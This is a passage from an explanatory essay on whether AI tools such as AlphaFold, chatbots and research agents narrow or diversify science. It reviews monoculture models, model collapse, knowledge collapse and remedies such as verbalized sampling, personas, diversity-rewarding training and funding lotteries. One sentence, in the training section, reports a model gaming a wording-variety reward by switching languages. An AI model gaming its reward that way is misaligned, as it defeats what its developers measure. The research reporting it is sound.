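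The follow-up work is still valuable because many of the additional structures show a protein changing shape or binding to another molecule, which AlphaFold2 doesn't reveal. Hill and Stein also found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed, so some of the follow-up work may have replaced work on other proteins. They cite research by Qian (2026), separate from the study of grant proposals, that found structural biologists were turning away from well-predicted proteins. That finding is hard to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's results.

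There is better agreement about the biologists who use structures. Both studies of their work found a shift towards proteins that had been neglected.

### Where a tool helps most

Sun and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why one AI tool might widen research while another narrows it. They compare the chance that a project succeeds with the tool to the chance without it:

$$r(z) = \frac{h_{\text{with AI}}(z)}{h_{\text{without AI}}(z)}$$

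Here *z* is the project's distance from existing knowledge. If the ratio is larger for distant projects, the tool encourages exploration. If it is larger for familiar projects, the tool makes them even more attractive.

Suppose a familiar project has a 60% chance of earning 1 point, while an unfamiliar one has a 10% chance of earning 4. On average they earn 0.6 and 0.4, so a scientist picks the familiar project. A tool that raises the chances to 66% and 30% changes the averages to 0.66 and 1.2, and the scientist switches. A tool that raises them to 90% and 12% changes the averages to 0.9 and 0.48, so the scientist has even more reason to stay with the familiar project. Both tools make both projects more likely to succeed, so a test of accuracy alone wouldn't show which tool narrows research.

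Molecular replacement, an older method for interpreting X-ray data, starts from the known structure of a related protein, so it helped mostly with proteins that had well-studied relatives. Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold, scientists used methods of this kind much more often for proteins without such relatives, because a predicted structure could serve as the starting point.

This explanation fits Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI are concentrated in areas with plentiful data. AlphaFold also learned from existing data, but its predictions were often accurate enough to be useful for proteins whose structures nobody had solved.

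### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that its model had worked on about 4,000 problems, fully solved 63% of the 372, and proved special cases of another 27%. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

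djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. This is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

These results show that AI can now solve problems that generations of mathematicians couldn't. But the count doesn't measure how varied the solutions are, because it would still be 32 if every problem came from one branch of mathematics and was solved with the same trick. A ranking by mentions also favours famous problems, which many people have already worked on, over questions that nobody thought to ask.

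OpenAI's results are better evidence of breadth because they cover most broad areas of mathematics. But people posed the problems, so the spread partly reflects the list the model received. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples to other people's conjectures. Researchers could test the variety of methods by comparing the main techniques in the 372 papers with those in a similar set of human proofs.

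The mathematicians' first reactions suggest that some of the solutions applied known methods to problems where they hadn't been used before. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. The trick and two papers that used it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative".

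This is only one mathematician's experience, but it complicates the evidence on research ideas. Chen and colleagues found that language models propose connecting separate bodies of work far more often than scientists do, which makes their proposals look repetitive when taken together. In mathematics, the same tendency may be an advantage, because a known method can solve a distant problem and a computer can often check the solution.

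In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) sees more than recombination. He writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers and expects mathematicians to do many new things with these ideas once they understand them. AI would then have widened the range of methods in human mathematics. But if mathematicians accept the answers without learning the methods, they will have more theorems but not necessarily more ways of thinking.

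### Cheap ideas and slow tests

Outside mathematics and computing, a scientist usually has to test an idea in the physical world. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a growing gap between how fast AI agents can produce hypotheses and how fast laboratories can check them, given that laboratories must wait for cells to grow and chemical reactions to finish.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed more than 600 scientists. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. They also reported getting more insights from other fields, but said they had larger backlogs of untested hypotheses, spent substantial time checking AI output, and were tending towards safer questions. These are the scientists' own impressions, and the survey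 can't show that AI caused the shift to safer questions.

More ideas could even reduce the variety of what a laboratory tests. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a year, nine conventional and one a long shot, and can run ten experiments, so it tests them all. An AI system then gives it 100 ideas in the same proportions, but the laboratory can still run only ten experiments. If it picks the ideas most likely to work, it tests ten conventional ones and no long shots. This is a realistic way to choose, because the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was novel.

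Developers of AI agents face a similar choice. Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents tuned for caution can drift towards what scientists already know, while those tuned for originality are more likely to be wrong. A laboratory with little time for experiments has good reason to prefer cautious agents.

Two of Google DeepMind's own examples show the difference between faster ideas and more varied ones. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. Co-Scientist, DeepMind's research agent, suggested the same explanation in two days. This could have saved years, but the team already had the idea. At Stanford, Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. In tests on human liver cells, neither of the two drugs Peltz chose helped, but two of the three Co-Scientist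 chose did. Here the agent led the laboratory to test something it would otherwise have missed, though with only five drugs, luck could explain much of the difference.

AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, which biologists can use to judge which unfamiliar proteins are worth an expensive experiment. Sun and colleagues found the shift towards novel proteins mainly where these scores were high. Open-ended hypotheses from chatbots do not yet come with a similarly reliable measure of confidence, so a scientist with a hundred AI suggestions and money for ten experiments has to judge the unfamiliar ones largely unaided.

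## Could the narrowing feed on itself?

A scientist with a hundred AI suggestions and money for ten experiments could test the ten the AI ranks highest. If other laboratories do the same with the same AI, each may be choosing sensibly while the field as a whole does badly. Reliance by many people on the same method, model or tool is called a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

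### Two firms and one algorithm

A monoculture can do harm even when no disease strikes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest person on its list who is still available.

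Suppose there are three candidates and one is outstanding. Each recruiter independently ranks that person first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does so 65%, 20% and 15% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so one of them gets the outstanding candidate 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm hires that person 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm does 70% of the time, because its recruiter judged the candidates independently. One of the two firms therefore gets the outstanding candidate 88% of the time.

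Both firms would do better with their recruiters, but neither gains by switching back alone. When both use the algorithm, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, and a firm that switches back alone has about 42.3%. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithm will create this trap however good the recruiters are. The trap disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking gives the best possible result.

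The loss also has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms choosing selfishly achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that each source of advice is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. But two firms can't hire the same person, so even firms with identical lists end up with different candidates, whereas ten laboratories can all pursue the same idea.

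### Ten laboratories and ten directions

Suppose a discovery lies in one of ten equally likely research directions, and ten laboratories each pick one. If they pick at random, some directions get several laboratories and others get none. The chance that at least one laboratory picks the right direction is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose an AI model picks the right direction 20% of the time.

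| How the laboratories choose | Chance that a given laboratory is right | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each picks at random | 10% | 65% |
| All follow one model | 20% | 20% |
| They divide among three independent models | 20% | 49% |
| They divide among five independent models | 20% | 67% |
| Each takes a different direction | 10% | 100% |

Following the model doubles each laboratory's chance of being right, but when every laboratory follows it, the chance that at least one is right falls by more than two-thirds. Using several models helps, though it takes five independent ones to beat random choice, and real models are not independent because they share many of their mistakes.

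A shared model that is right more than 65% of the time would be better for everyone. Between 10% and 65%, each laboratory gains by following it but the field loses. The loss is largest when models are only just better than guessing and shrinks as they improve, so better models could eventually remove the problem. But the threshold rises with the number of laboratories that would otherwise choose at random, to 88% for 20 laboratories and over 99% for 50.

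In the example, the field also gets only one attempt. If the model's first choice fails, the laboratories can ask for its second, so the main harm may be delay. In mathematics, where a computer can often check a proof quickly, the delay might be short. In medicine, where testing an idea can take a series of clinical trials, it might be ten years.

As in Kitcher's model, having to share credit gives scientists a reason to leave a crowded research direction. Each of the ten laboratories that follow the AI model can expect 2% of the prize, while one that moves alone to another direction has an 8.9% chance of a discovery it needn't share. Leaving becomes much harder if the alternatives disappear from the literature or if reviewers and funders reject them.

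### When models learn from AI-written papers

Alternatives could vanish from the literature if developers train new models on text that older models wrote. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes an experiment in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. By the ninth generation, the output had degraded into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours, an effect researchers call model collapse.

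Rare ideas disappear first. If one paper in 1,000 discusses an idea, and a model writes 1,000 new papers that each have the same chance of discussing it, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. In that case, a model trained only on the new papers could not learn the idea.

But developers keep the old papers. Peterson cites work showing that keeping human data in the training set can prevent the loss under some conditions, though other work found that even small amounts of AI-generated data can damage an image model. A paper polished by a chatbot may also report new measurements, which give the next model information that the previous one lacked.

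Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the narrowing could nevertheless compound as AI-assisted papers make up more of the training data. They also found that 12 leading models from four companies proposed similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. This confirms that the models are alike, but not that AI-written papers made them so.

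The loop can also run without any retraining. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), models' answers become less varied when their searches return documents they wrote themselves. People can create a similar loop. A writer might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write an article about them, which another model later finds and treats as independent evidence. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't catch this, because a person wrote the words. A scientist who takes the structure of a review article from a chatbot could narrow a field in the same way.

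How quickly developers retrain AI systems also matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who form beliefs by averaging their contacts' beliefs with the output of an AI system that learns from everyone's beliefs. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly repeats opinions it helped to form, and no weighting of its training data reliably improves what people learn. Slower updating can help, as can using separate systems for separate topics, which keeps an error in one topic from spreading to the others.

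These experiments and models make the loop plausible. None of them shows that it has begun to narrow the ideas scientists get from AI.

### Reviewers and funders

AI is already part of peer review. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues used changes in word frequencies to estimate that language models had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. Those reviews were written within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so the share is probably higher now.

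AI-assisted review could narrow research if the reviewer's model favours the kind of idea that the author's model suggests, and some models rate AI hypotheses as more novel than scientists' own. Review would also catch fewer errors, since a model that shares the author's blind spots is likely to accept the same wrong argument. But human reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals in the grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues ran, so an AI reviewer could improve on them without favouring new ideas very much. To tell which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare the papers that human and AI reviewers accept from the same set of submissions, because the amount of AI text in reviews doesn't show this.

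Funders could reinforce the narrowing by favoring proposals that resemble what they funded before. The evidence is mixed, because heavier use of AI was associated with slightly more grants at the NIH but no detectable increase at the NSF. In the ten-laboratory example, leaving the crowd remains worthwhile unless it cuts a laboratory's chance of funding by more than three quarters. A funder's mild preference for familiar work would therefore make the crowd larger, but it wouldn't keep every laboratory in it.

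Funding for AI research poses a different risk. Bisht and colleagues point out that major funding bodies are now backing autonomous AI researchers, and they worry that such projects will favour problems with plenty of data and an easily measured goal. For example, a system can search for battery materials that conduct ions well, but somebody has to decide whether batteries are held back by conductivity rather than by cost or ease of manufacture.

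### Can a whole society lose knowledge?

Some economists and political scientists have modelled a more extreme outcome, known as knowledge collapse. In Peterson's simulation, knowledge is a bell-shaped curve with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn in the traditional way, which can yield any idea on the curve, or to pay less for AI, which offers only ideas near the middle. The community's shared knowledge is a curve built from the 100 most recent ideas.

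People earn more when they bring the shared curve closer to the true one, so rare ideas become more valuable as the edges of the shared curve thin out. Some people should then go back to looking for them. Whether enough do depends on the price difference and on how quickly people notice what rare ideas are worth. Peterson measures the gap between the two curves on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper.

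Turnover between generations makes the narrowing steadily worse because each new generation assumes that the shared curve it inherits is all there is to know. In runs with no turnover, the edges thinned but the problem didn't keep getting worse. The effect was also minimal when the AI omitted only very rare ideas, more than two standard deviations from the centre. Peterson's default AI omits everything beyond 0.75 standard deviations, or nearly half the curve. This harsh assumption fits poorly with the AI proofs of 2026 that applied a known method to a distant problem.

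*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different mechanism with a similar outcome. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both. When doctors work through a hard case, they help their patient and also add a little to general medical knowledge, but they get no reward for adding to it. An AI that gives good advice on each patient makes working through the case less worthwhile, so doctors put in less effort and general knowledge stops growing.

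The model treats general knowledge as the precision *X* with which people know a changing world. In simplified notation,

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + E} + \Sigma^2$$

where *E* is what people's effort adds and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. Suppose *X* is 4, *E* is 1 and Σ² is 0.05. Then 1/5 + 0.05 is 0.25, so *X* stays at 4. If AI halves people's effort, *X* falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles at 2.9. In the full model, it falls further, because people with less general knowledge get less out of their own effort and so make even less of it.

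Whether *X* falls to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% drop in the payoff from effort reduces effort by more than about 4%, a sufficiently accurate AI eliminates general knowledge. If people respond less strongly, knowledge shrinks as AI improves but doesn't vanish. In both cases, welfare first rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate.

### Does the model describe science?

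Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to AI, and that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure this. They also criticise the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. This assumption is wrong for mathematics, where AI systems solved many open problems in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues do include a version of the model in which AI adds general knowledge. In that version, better advice on particular cases still reduces people's knowledge, but not to zero.

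The best evidence for the mechanism comes from programming. The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another in public, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company documents. That knowledge might still exist, but fewer people could use it.

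Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real communities have older members who can teach what they know. For example, a professor who learned statistics before chatbots can still spot a student's mistake, though this protection lasts only as long as such people are around.

For science, the more serious problem may be the model's assumption that people gain nothing from adding to general knowledge. Scientists get jobs, grants and prizes for doing that. The model therefore fits a programmer fixing a bug better than it fits a biologist hoping to be the first to explain a disease.

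It also matters whether people notice when easily obtained knowledge has failed them. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copied information goes out of date and somebody still has to do the work of learning what has changed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a recent simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy from an AI. The population was again no better off, unless people relearned for themselves when a copied answer failed.

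### Illusions of understanding

Scientists may not notice the failure. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could lead science to produce more while understanding less. They describe four roles scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate stands in for human participants or other data, a Quant analyses results, and an Arbiter reviews papers. In each role, AI seems faster and more objective than people, which makes it easy to trust too much.

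Messeri and Crockett expect this trust to produce two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. Something similar happened when social scientists moved their studies online, and questionnaires, which are easy to run there, became more common than observing what people do. In a monoculture of knowers, people with different backgrounds are replaced by AI that reflects the viewpoints of its developers and training data.

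Each monoculture makes its own narrowness hard to notice. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test, which Messeri and Crockett call the illusion of exploratory breadth. They may also believe that AI has no viewpoint or that it represents every viewpoint. A researcher whose model predicts a disease accurately may believe they understand its cause.

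The evidence for these illusions comes mostly from people who are not scientists. In experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and students did the same after answering test questions with AI. Scientists working in their own field should be harder to fool, and Messeri and Crockett consider AI less risky for tasks within a person's expertise. Their case also relies on studies in which diverse teams solved problems better, but the largest review of such teams found only tiny average benefits. The argument that a field should keep pursuing several approaches doesn't depend on those studies.

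*Of opaque oracles*, a philosophy paper cited in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), argues that depending on AI in science poses "no novel problems for social epistemology", the study of how people gain knowledge from one another. This is partly right, because scientists have always relied on colleagues' results that they couldn't check. But scientists who all rely on the same model will repeat the same mistakes, while those who rely on different colleagues will make different ones.

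AI doesn't have to pursue the same ideas as most scientists, either. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes an AI system that used a simulation of human scientists to find hypotheses they would probably have missed for years. It also warns that most AI for science now relies on similar neural networks.

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used a simulation to test the worry about monocultures of knowing. Each research team makes a series of either-or choices, such as which animal to test a drug on and which software to use, and how well one choice works can depend on the others. Teams can experiment within their speciality, copy a more successful neighbour or ask an AI, which advises only on the computational choices.

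When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the computational decisions were largely separate from the teams' other decisions and teams used the advice in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only under similar conditions. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions, but a real laboratory would have to tell the AI things that scientists rarely write down, such as which patients are likely to stop taking their pills.

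## What keeps research varied when everyone has the same tools?

Advice tailored to each laboratory was the most dependable remedy in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, but it requires laboratories to tell the AI a great deal about themselves. Other remedies require less of them. Developers can train models to give more varied answers, scientists can change how they use the models, and funders can pay for work that the models are unlikely to suggest. Researchers have tested the changes to models and to how scientists use them mostly on benchmarks, short tasks and small simulations, while funders have tried some of their remedies on working scientists.

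### Asking for several answers at once

A scientist who asks a model for one idea usually gets the model's most likely answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead ask the model for five answers and an estimate of each one's probability. They reason that a model asked for one coffee joke will most likely give its most common one, while a model asked for several jokes with probabilities will most likely give a list that reflects the range of jokes in its training text. A user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%.

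Across poems, stories and jokes, this method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, as measured by embeddings. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs of jokes averaged 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time and 3.01 with this method. A plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, so most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. The probabilities added more for poems (2.39, against 2.07 for a plain list) and stories (3.06 against 2.76).

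*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. With 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage when simply asked for all the answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. The basic method also lowers quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

Asking for a list also makes research ideas more varied. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing a model. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 300 promising combinations of three blocks. Their variety score, an effective number of distinct ideas, would be 300 if no two combinations shared a block and 1 if all were identical. Across 300 separate conversations, Claude scored 56.5 and Gemini 97.4. When each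 model wrote all 300 in one conversation and could see what it had already proposed, the scores rose to 197.9 and 182.7. Nobody rated the quality of those longer lists, so the more varied ideas may have been worse.

Asking an AI for a list of ideas gives each scientist more variety, but a field needs the ideas to differ from one scientist to the next. If a thousand scientists each ask for five ideas and pursue the first, many may still pursue the same one.

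### Borrowed points of view

Giving the model a different character to play in each conversation is one way to make conversations differ. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten ideas each for fitness products. They sorted every idea by the area of fitness it served, the need it met and its form, and counted the different combinations. The table shows averages for groups of ten people or ten sessions:

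| Source of the ideas | Combinations among 100 ideas | Combinations among the ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o as fitness entrepreneurs | 50.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o as randomly chosen ordinary people | 57.4 | 9.5 |

The ordinary characters, who included a retired politician and an ink chemist, brought the model close to human variety. Deng and colleagues explain that each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, while every session of a model starts from the same mixture. A character moves the session to a different part of that mixture and keeps it there, so the ten ideas within each session become more alike. To counter this, the researchers had the model write short titles and revise them to be more different from one another before writing out the ideas. Together with the ordinary characters, this produced more variety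 than the human group.

Newer models may need more of this help. In groups of ten sessions, GPT-4o's first ideas covered an average of 8.7 of the 28 categories, while those of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2, compared with the three that ten identical ideas would cover. Characters still made the newer model's first ideas much more varied, but ordinary people no longer produced more variety than entrepreneurs.

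Personas helped AI judges less. Bao and colleagues gave judging models a persona built from each scientist's own ideas. This usually brought the models' ratings slightly closer to the scientist's, but it made the model with web search worse at judging novelty. Extra literature didn't fix the models' tendency to avoid proposing null hypotheses either. A persona may give a model an unusual starting point without giving it an expert's judgement.

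Scientists may keep more of their own points of view if they write down their ideas before consulting a chatbot. Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this order in *Timing Matters*, with 60 people on a writing task. Those who used a language model from the start came up with fewer original ideas than those who first thought alone, and felt less confident in their own creativity. Writing ideas down first takes only a little time, but the evidence for it comes from a small writing study, and a scientist could still drop a good idea of their own after seeing the model's.

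### Training that rewards variety

Developers can also change the model itself. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called DARLING. The model writes eight replies to each prompt, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. Each reply's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning.

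Suppose a model writes four jokes. Two are the same joke, with a quality score of 6, and the other two differ from it and from each other and score 5 each. Ordinary training would favour the repeated joke. DARLING multiplies each joke's score by the fraction of the other replies that differ from it, so each copy earns 6 × 2/3 = 4, while the other two jokes keep their 5. Training now makes those two jokes more likely.

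On a test of variety, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 2.95 distinct answers per prompt. Further training on quality alone lowered this to 2.31, while DARLING raised it to 4.26. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the original model gave Amazon every time, while the DARLING-trained model gave three different brands.

The quality of the replies rose as well. The 70B model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness was 80.4% with DARLING and 73.3% with training on quality alone. GPT-4o judged these replies, and AI judges can share the preferences of the models they judge, so the maths results are better evidence. On competition problems, a small model trained with DARLING gave the right answer 26.9% of the time, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training. Given 128 tries, it found the answer at least once for 61.0% of problems, compared with 53.4%. DARLING did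 worse only on a set of hard prompts, where an 8B model's win rate was 31.1% instead of 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

A reward for variety has to measure meaning. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording instead, the model learned to get the reward by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty, and it did worse at maths than after ordinary training.

Other teams are developing similar methods. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different kinds of answer in response to special markers, and *PRISM* (2026) reports keeping a model's solutions to maths and coding problems varied during later training. Scientists can't apply these methods to a commercial chatbot themselves, so they depend on its developers to do it.

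### Several models instead of one

Using several different models might also preserve the range of ideas when models learn from one another's writing. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with very small models and text from Wikipedia. They divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a model. In each round, the copies wrote new passages, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies as training text for the next round. After every round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

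A single model trained on everything did best at first but then quickly got worse. Four models did best on average over ten rounds, and the best number rose to sixteen with larger models and more text. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in every round narrowed the gap but did not change the pattern. The sixteen models predicted poorly at first because each started with little text.

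These results don't apply directly to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The copies differed because each had read different text, whereas the big companies train their models on much of the same text. Some of the benefit may also come from each copy learning less from bad text, as Hodel and West acknowledge. The results also concern how accurately the models predicted text, which is only loosely related to the variety of ideas. They better support building specialised models on unusual data than asking three popular chatbots the same question. In Tang and Yang's experiment, using several models closed only about a third of the gap with human papers.

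### Sharing out ideas across a field

A service that advises a whole field could give different people different ideas. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built such a system for 95 AI researchers. It reads up to 15 of each person's papers, summarises their skills and open problems, and proposes five directions. A model rates how well each direction fits the person, from 0 to 1. The system then assigns one direction to each researcher, using

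$$\text{score} = \text{fit} - 0.2 \times \text{similarity to the closest idea already assigned}$$

An idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7 to someone else's idea gets a score of 0.66. An idea with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.69, so the system picks it, even though it suits the researcher slightly less.

When the system gave everyone their best-fitting idea, the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. The penalty cut this to 0.608, while the average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. Detailed profiles alone weren't enough. When the model proposed a single direction per person, the similarity was 0.706 with detailed profiles and 0.704 with short biographies. A stronger model made the best-fitting ideas more alike, raising the similarity to 0.689.

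In blind comparisons, 16 AI researchers more often preferred this system's sets of ideas to those from a simple prompt, for both quality and breadth. But a language model judged the fit, and the 95 researchers didn't rate or pursue their own suggestions. The system also has to keep track of the ideas it has suggested to everyone else. A popular chatbot could in principle keep track of this, though scientists might not want a company to steer them away from an idea because a rival had asked first.

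### Looking where scientists don't

AI can also look for ideas that scientists are unlikely to have. Raynaud's disorder restricts blood flow to the fingers. The information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one body of research linked the disorder to thick blood, while another showed that fish oil thins blood. Nobody had made the connection because hardly anyone worked in both fields. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and experiments later supported it.

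Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, turned this into a general method. They built a network that links materials, their properties and the scientists who wrote about them. A random walk starts at a property, such as the ability to store electric polarisation, and moves to a random paper that mentions it. It then moves to a random author or material from that paper, then to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. If walks often lead from a property to a material, some scientist is well placed to connect the two.

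A test of the method used only work published through 2001 to predict which materials would be found to have certain properties by 2018. On average, the predictions were about twice as accurate as those of a model that used only the papers' text. For Covid-19, 36% to 38% of the method's suggested treatments entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of the text-based model's suggestions.

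The AI can then use the same network to find hypotheses that researchers are unlikely to pursue. It looks for pairs that the research content suggests are related but that the walker rarely connects. In an earlier version, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) report that such "alien" hypotheses showed no loss of scientific promise. But they judged promise from calculated properties, so many of the suggestions could still fail in the laboratory.

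Artiles and colleagues applied the idea to whole research proposals. One small model learned which building blocks tend to appear together in papers, and another learned from the records of 39,791 authors which combinations existing researchers are equipped to think of. The system ranks every combination by

$$F = (1 - \beta)\,C + \beta\,U$$

where *C* measures how well the blocks fit together, *U* measures how far the combination is from what any group of authors would reach, and β sets the balance between them. With β at 0.7, the best 300 combinations scored 225 for variety, compared with 198 for Claude's single long list and 250 for random combinations. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave these ideas and Claude's the same average quality, 4.03, and the random ones 3.75.

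That test was small, with ten ideas per method, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools. A test on later papers is more informative. The system used only papers from before 2025 to pick 10,000 of 1.1 million possible combinations. With β at 0, its picks included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, but only 29 that were entirely new. With β at 0.4, the total fell to 453 and the number of new ones rose to 40. At 0.9, the system found none. Some loss is unavoidable because the method seeks ideas that people won't have soon. For the same reason, it is hard to tell an overlooked idea from a bad one. The researchers also warn that some combinations are rare because scientists avoid them for ethical or safety reasons.

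### Keeping research agents apart

Research ideas that start out varied may become more alike as AI agents develop them. Artiles and colleagues had agents turn ten ideas from each method into reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas concerned interpretability, the study of how models work inside, but the agents drifted towards this popular topic as they refined the ideas, and eight of the ten finished reports were about it. None of the ten ideas from the crowd-avoiding method drifted that way.

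In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) try to keep agents exploring in parallel. Their agents form teams around different hypotheses, criticise proposals before using computing time on them, and share failures as well as successes so that others don't repeat the failures. Starting from an already improved method for training a small language model, the teams found seven further improvements, while a single agent found none. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the teams also beat the strongest earlier agent with the same budget of experiments. These results don't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from better criticism. Sharing can also reduce variety. Ahmad and colleagues found that agents who saw one another's scores converged on an early leader.

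### What funders have tried

Funders can protect unusual work without knowing which ideas came from AI. One way is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder draws some or all of the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals that reviewers can't separate. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020) reports that 63% of the New Zealand applicants who answered a survey accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40% did for other kinds of grant.

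Evidence on whether lotteries lead to more varied research is much thinner, and simple arithmetic suggests the effect is modest. Suppose a funder can support 20 of 100 proposals, and reviewers have ranked one unusual proposal in the top 20 and five more among the next 30. Strict ranking funds one unusual project. If the funder instead supports the top ten, all conventional, and draws ten more at random from the next 40, it funds 1.5 unusual projects on average. A lottery also can't add variety that the applicants didn't supply, so if most of them took their ideas from the same model, most of the winners will have done so too.

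There is better evidence for longer and more forgiving grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The institute, an American charity, funds people for years and tolerates early failure. Its investigators published 39% more papers and 96% more in the top 1% by citations, and they moved into newer topics. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones. The institute chose its investigators for their promise, so the comparison may overstate the benefit, but it uses data from real careers.

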